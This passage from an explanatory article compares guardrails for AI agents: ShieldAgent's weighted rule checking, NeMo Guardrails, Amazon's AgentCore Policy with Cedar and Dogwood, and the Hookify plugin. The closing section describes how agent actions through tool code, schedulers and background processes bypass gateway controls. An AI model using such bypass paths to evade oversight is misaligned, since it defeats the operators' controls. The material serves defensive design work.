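5. Learn the rules' weights from actions labelled safe or unsafe.

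One rule from the handbook of GitLab, a software company, becomes:

(is_confidential_data ∧ ¬user_authorized) → ¬delete_data

This means that if the data is confidential and the user isn't authorised, the agent must not delete it.

When the agent acts, ShieldAgent retrieves the rules for that action. A model plans how to check whether each term in them is true, such as by searching the agent's history or asking a small trained model a yes-or-no question. Code then checks the rules. This is the narrow-question arrangement on a large scale.

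To reach a verdict, ShieldAgent compares taking the action with not taking it. The probability of each option is proportional to *e*<sup>*S*</sup>, where *S* is the total weight of the rules that the option satisfies. The guardrail allows the action if

*P*(action) − *P*(no action) ≥ ε,

where the operator chooses the threshold ε. Doing nothing never breaks a prohibition. If an action breaks prohibitions with a total weight of *W*, the difference is therefore (1 − *e*<sup>*W*</sup>) / (1 + *e*<sup>*W*</sup>).

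Suppose rule B has a weight of 3. Extraction has also produced a doubtful rule against opening any records after 6 p.m., with a weight of 0.2. With ε = −0.2, a nurse's requests turn out as follows:

| Request | Broken weight *W* | Difference | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medication at noon | 0 | 0 | Allow |
| Medication at 8 p.m. | 0.2 | −0.10 | Allow |
| Diagnosis at noon | 3 | −0.91 | Deny |

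A guardrail that blocks on any broken rule would also deny the evening request. Training lowers the weight of a rule that keeps flagging safe actions, so a badly translated rule does less damage. But the guardrail then allows some violations that it detects, and an operator who wants a rule to be absolute has to give it a very large weight.

The prompt for translating rules contains a logical mistake. Its example turns "only authorized users can access personal data" into a formula of this form:

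(authorised ∧ legitimate need) → access

This formula allows an unauthorised user to open the data, but is violated when an authorised user with a legitimate need doesn't open it. The implication should run the other way, from opening the data to having authorisation and a legitimate need. The GitLab rule above is correct, but reviewers of ShieldAgent's rules should check for this reversal.

Chen and colleagues tested the system on 3,110 recorded runs of a web agent, half of them safe. They produced the unsafe runs with two kinds of attack, and the table averages the results for both:

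| Guardrail | Accuracy | False-alarm rate | Broken rules identified | GPT-4o calls | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt with the whole policy | 74.6% | 7.1% | 31.5% | 1 | 6.5 |
| One prompt per rule | 81.8% | 16.6% | 72.0% | 29.3 | 77.7 |
| GuardAgent | 83.1% | 12.5% | 63.0% | 14.2 | 60.5 |
| ShieldAgent | 91.1% | 4.8% | 90.1% | 10.4 | 32.5 |

The guardrail with one prompt per rule blocks a run if it flags any rule, which explains its many false alarms. With about 29 independent verdicts per run, a false-alarm rate of 0.6% per rule is enough to produce an overall rate of 16.6%.

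The ShieldAgent paper gives the system's lead as 11.3% in its abstract and 10.2% in its results section, but its table shows a lead of 8 percentage points over GuardAgent, the next most accurate system. The paper also reports 64.7% fewer model calls and 58.2% less time than using one prompt per rule. A single prompt containing the whole policy takes a fifth of ShieldAgent's time.

The researchers designed each attack to break a policy they had already extracted, so the test can't reveal requirements that extraction missed. It also doesn't separate the effect of the weights from the effects of the refined rules and extra tools.

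Results were more modest when the guardrails gave feedback to a working agent. On GitLab tasks the agent completed, compliance rose from 22.8% without a guardrail to 50.7% with ShieldAgent. On map tasks, it rose from 67.9% to 80.5%.

### What current products translate

NeMo Guardrails, a software library from NVIDIA, lets operators combine search patterns, trained detectors and model judges. Operators write the patterns and prompts themselves instead of having a model translate a policy into them. According to NVIDIA's *Guardrail Catalog*, the example prompts for judges are a starting point that operators should evaluate and adapt.

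A configuration in Red Hat's *Enabling AI safety with NeMo Guardrails* combines a detector for names and contact details with search patterns for security terms. One pattern includes the word "password", so at the clinic it would match a patient's message saying "I forgot my password".

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Policy does translate plain-language rules. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, announced its general release in *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). The product checks tool calls at a gateway outside the agent's code. A model turns English sentences into Cedar, a language for access rules. For the clinic's rule B, the result could look like this:

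```
forbid (principal, action == AgentCore::Action::"read_records", resource)
when { principal.getTag("role") == "nursing" &&
       context.input.table == "diagnosis" };
```

The gateway denies any call that no rule permits, and a `forbid` rule overrides every `permit` rule. AWS's *Writing policies in natural language* advises against conditions such as "when the amount is reasonable". According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, automated reasoning checks for rules that are too permissive, too restrictive or impossible to satisfy.

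The generated rules are only candidates. AWS keeps them available for a week so that someone can review them and create policies from them (*PolicyGeneration*). Operators can also log a policy's verdicts without enforcing them, as AWS recommends for testing.

AgentCore also supports Dogwood, a newer language whose rules can refer to earlier events. AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes its translation tool, which splits a document into single rules and sets aside those that Dogwood can't express. A compiler checks that each translation is valid, but the document's owner has to judge whether it matches the intended meaning.

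An AWS example shows why that review matters. A bank wants to block a transfer if it would bring the total transferred in the past 12 hours above $50,000. The translation counts attempted transfers, including denied ones. Suppose a customer has moved $30,000 in that period and the gateway denies a further transfer of $25,000. It will then also deny a $10,000 transfer, although that would bring the real total to $40,000. AWS considers it safer to count attempts and recommends that the document specify whether denied transfers count.

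Dogwood also tracks only the current session, so a patient could get around the clinic's limit of two appointments a week by opening a new chat. And as InfoQ (2026) reports, rules about earlier events don't support the automated analysis available for Cedar.

A Dogwood rule can also use a detector to check for something narrow, such as a Social Security number in a bank dispute. The generated rule sends the dispute's description to the detector and denies the filing if the detector's confidence is at least 0.2. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026) mentions detectors for harmful content and exposed sensitive information. AWS's AgentCore documentation adds one for prompt attacks, but none of these detectors is designed to recognise false hope.

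Anthropic's *Hookify* describes a plugin that lets individual programmers create rules for Claude Code. A user can type a request such as "Warn me when I use rm -rf commands" (`rm -rf` deletes whole folders), and the plugin saves a short text file with a search pattern, `rm\s+-rf`, and an instruction to warn or block. It can also propose rules based on behaviour the user has corrected in the conversation.

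The plugin's patterns have the same weaknesses as any word list. The pattern for `rm -rf` misses `rm -fr`, which does the same thing. A sample rule in *Hookify Plugin*, the plugin's documentation, blocks every command that contains "format", including the harmless `npm run format`, which many projects use to tidy their code.

| Product | What it translates | Into what form | Does a person approve the result? |
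|---|---|---|---|
| NeMo Guardrails | Nothing, in the examples above | Patterns and prompts written by the operator | The operator writes them |
| AgentCore Policy | Single rules or whole documents | Cedar or Dogwood | Yes, someone reviews the candidates and creates policies from them |
| Hookify | A user's request or past corrections | A text file with a search pattern | The documentation describes no separate approval, and rules apply from the next tool use |

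The hookify command can ask the user questions while it works, according to skills.cat's *Claude Command (Imported): hookify*, so some users may confirm a rule before the plugin saves it.

### Actions that neither method inspects

A program and a judge at the same gateway both miss any action that bypasses it. Toyoda, Leung and U (2026), in *guardscope*, listed 15 paths by which an agent's decision can take effect. They then worked out which of these paths a control can check from different positions:

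| Position of the control | Paths it always checks |
|---|---|
| Gateway for remote tools | 1 of 15 |
| Gateway that also carries traffic to local tools | 3 of 15 |
| Inside the software that runs the agent | 5 of 15 |
| In the operating system's kernel | 13 of 15 |

Five paths bypass every control outside the kernel, so combining those controls doesn't help. For example, a tool's own code can open a file directly, a scheduler can run a job later, and a background process can continue after the tool call ends.

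The researchers tested the analysis with 15 actions covering only four of the paths. A gateway combined with a permission check inside the agent's software examined all seven tool calls, but the other eight actions took effect without any check. A kernel-level control called ActPlane checked seven of those eight actions and none of the tool calls.

Together, the two would have checked 14 of the 15 actions. But the kernel can detect only low-level operations, such as a process opening the clinic's database. It could not detect that a nurse had asked for a diagnosis. Toyoda and colleagues also point out that a checked action can still get the wrong verdict.

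A system can block some actions outright instead of checking each one against a policy. In the tests, a network filter stopped both direct connections that the agent attempted, without evaluating any policy. The clinic's assistant only answers questions, looks up records and manages appointments, so the clinic doesn't need to give it a tool for running code.
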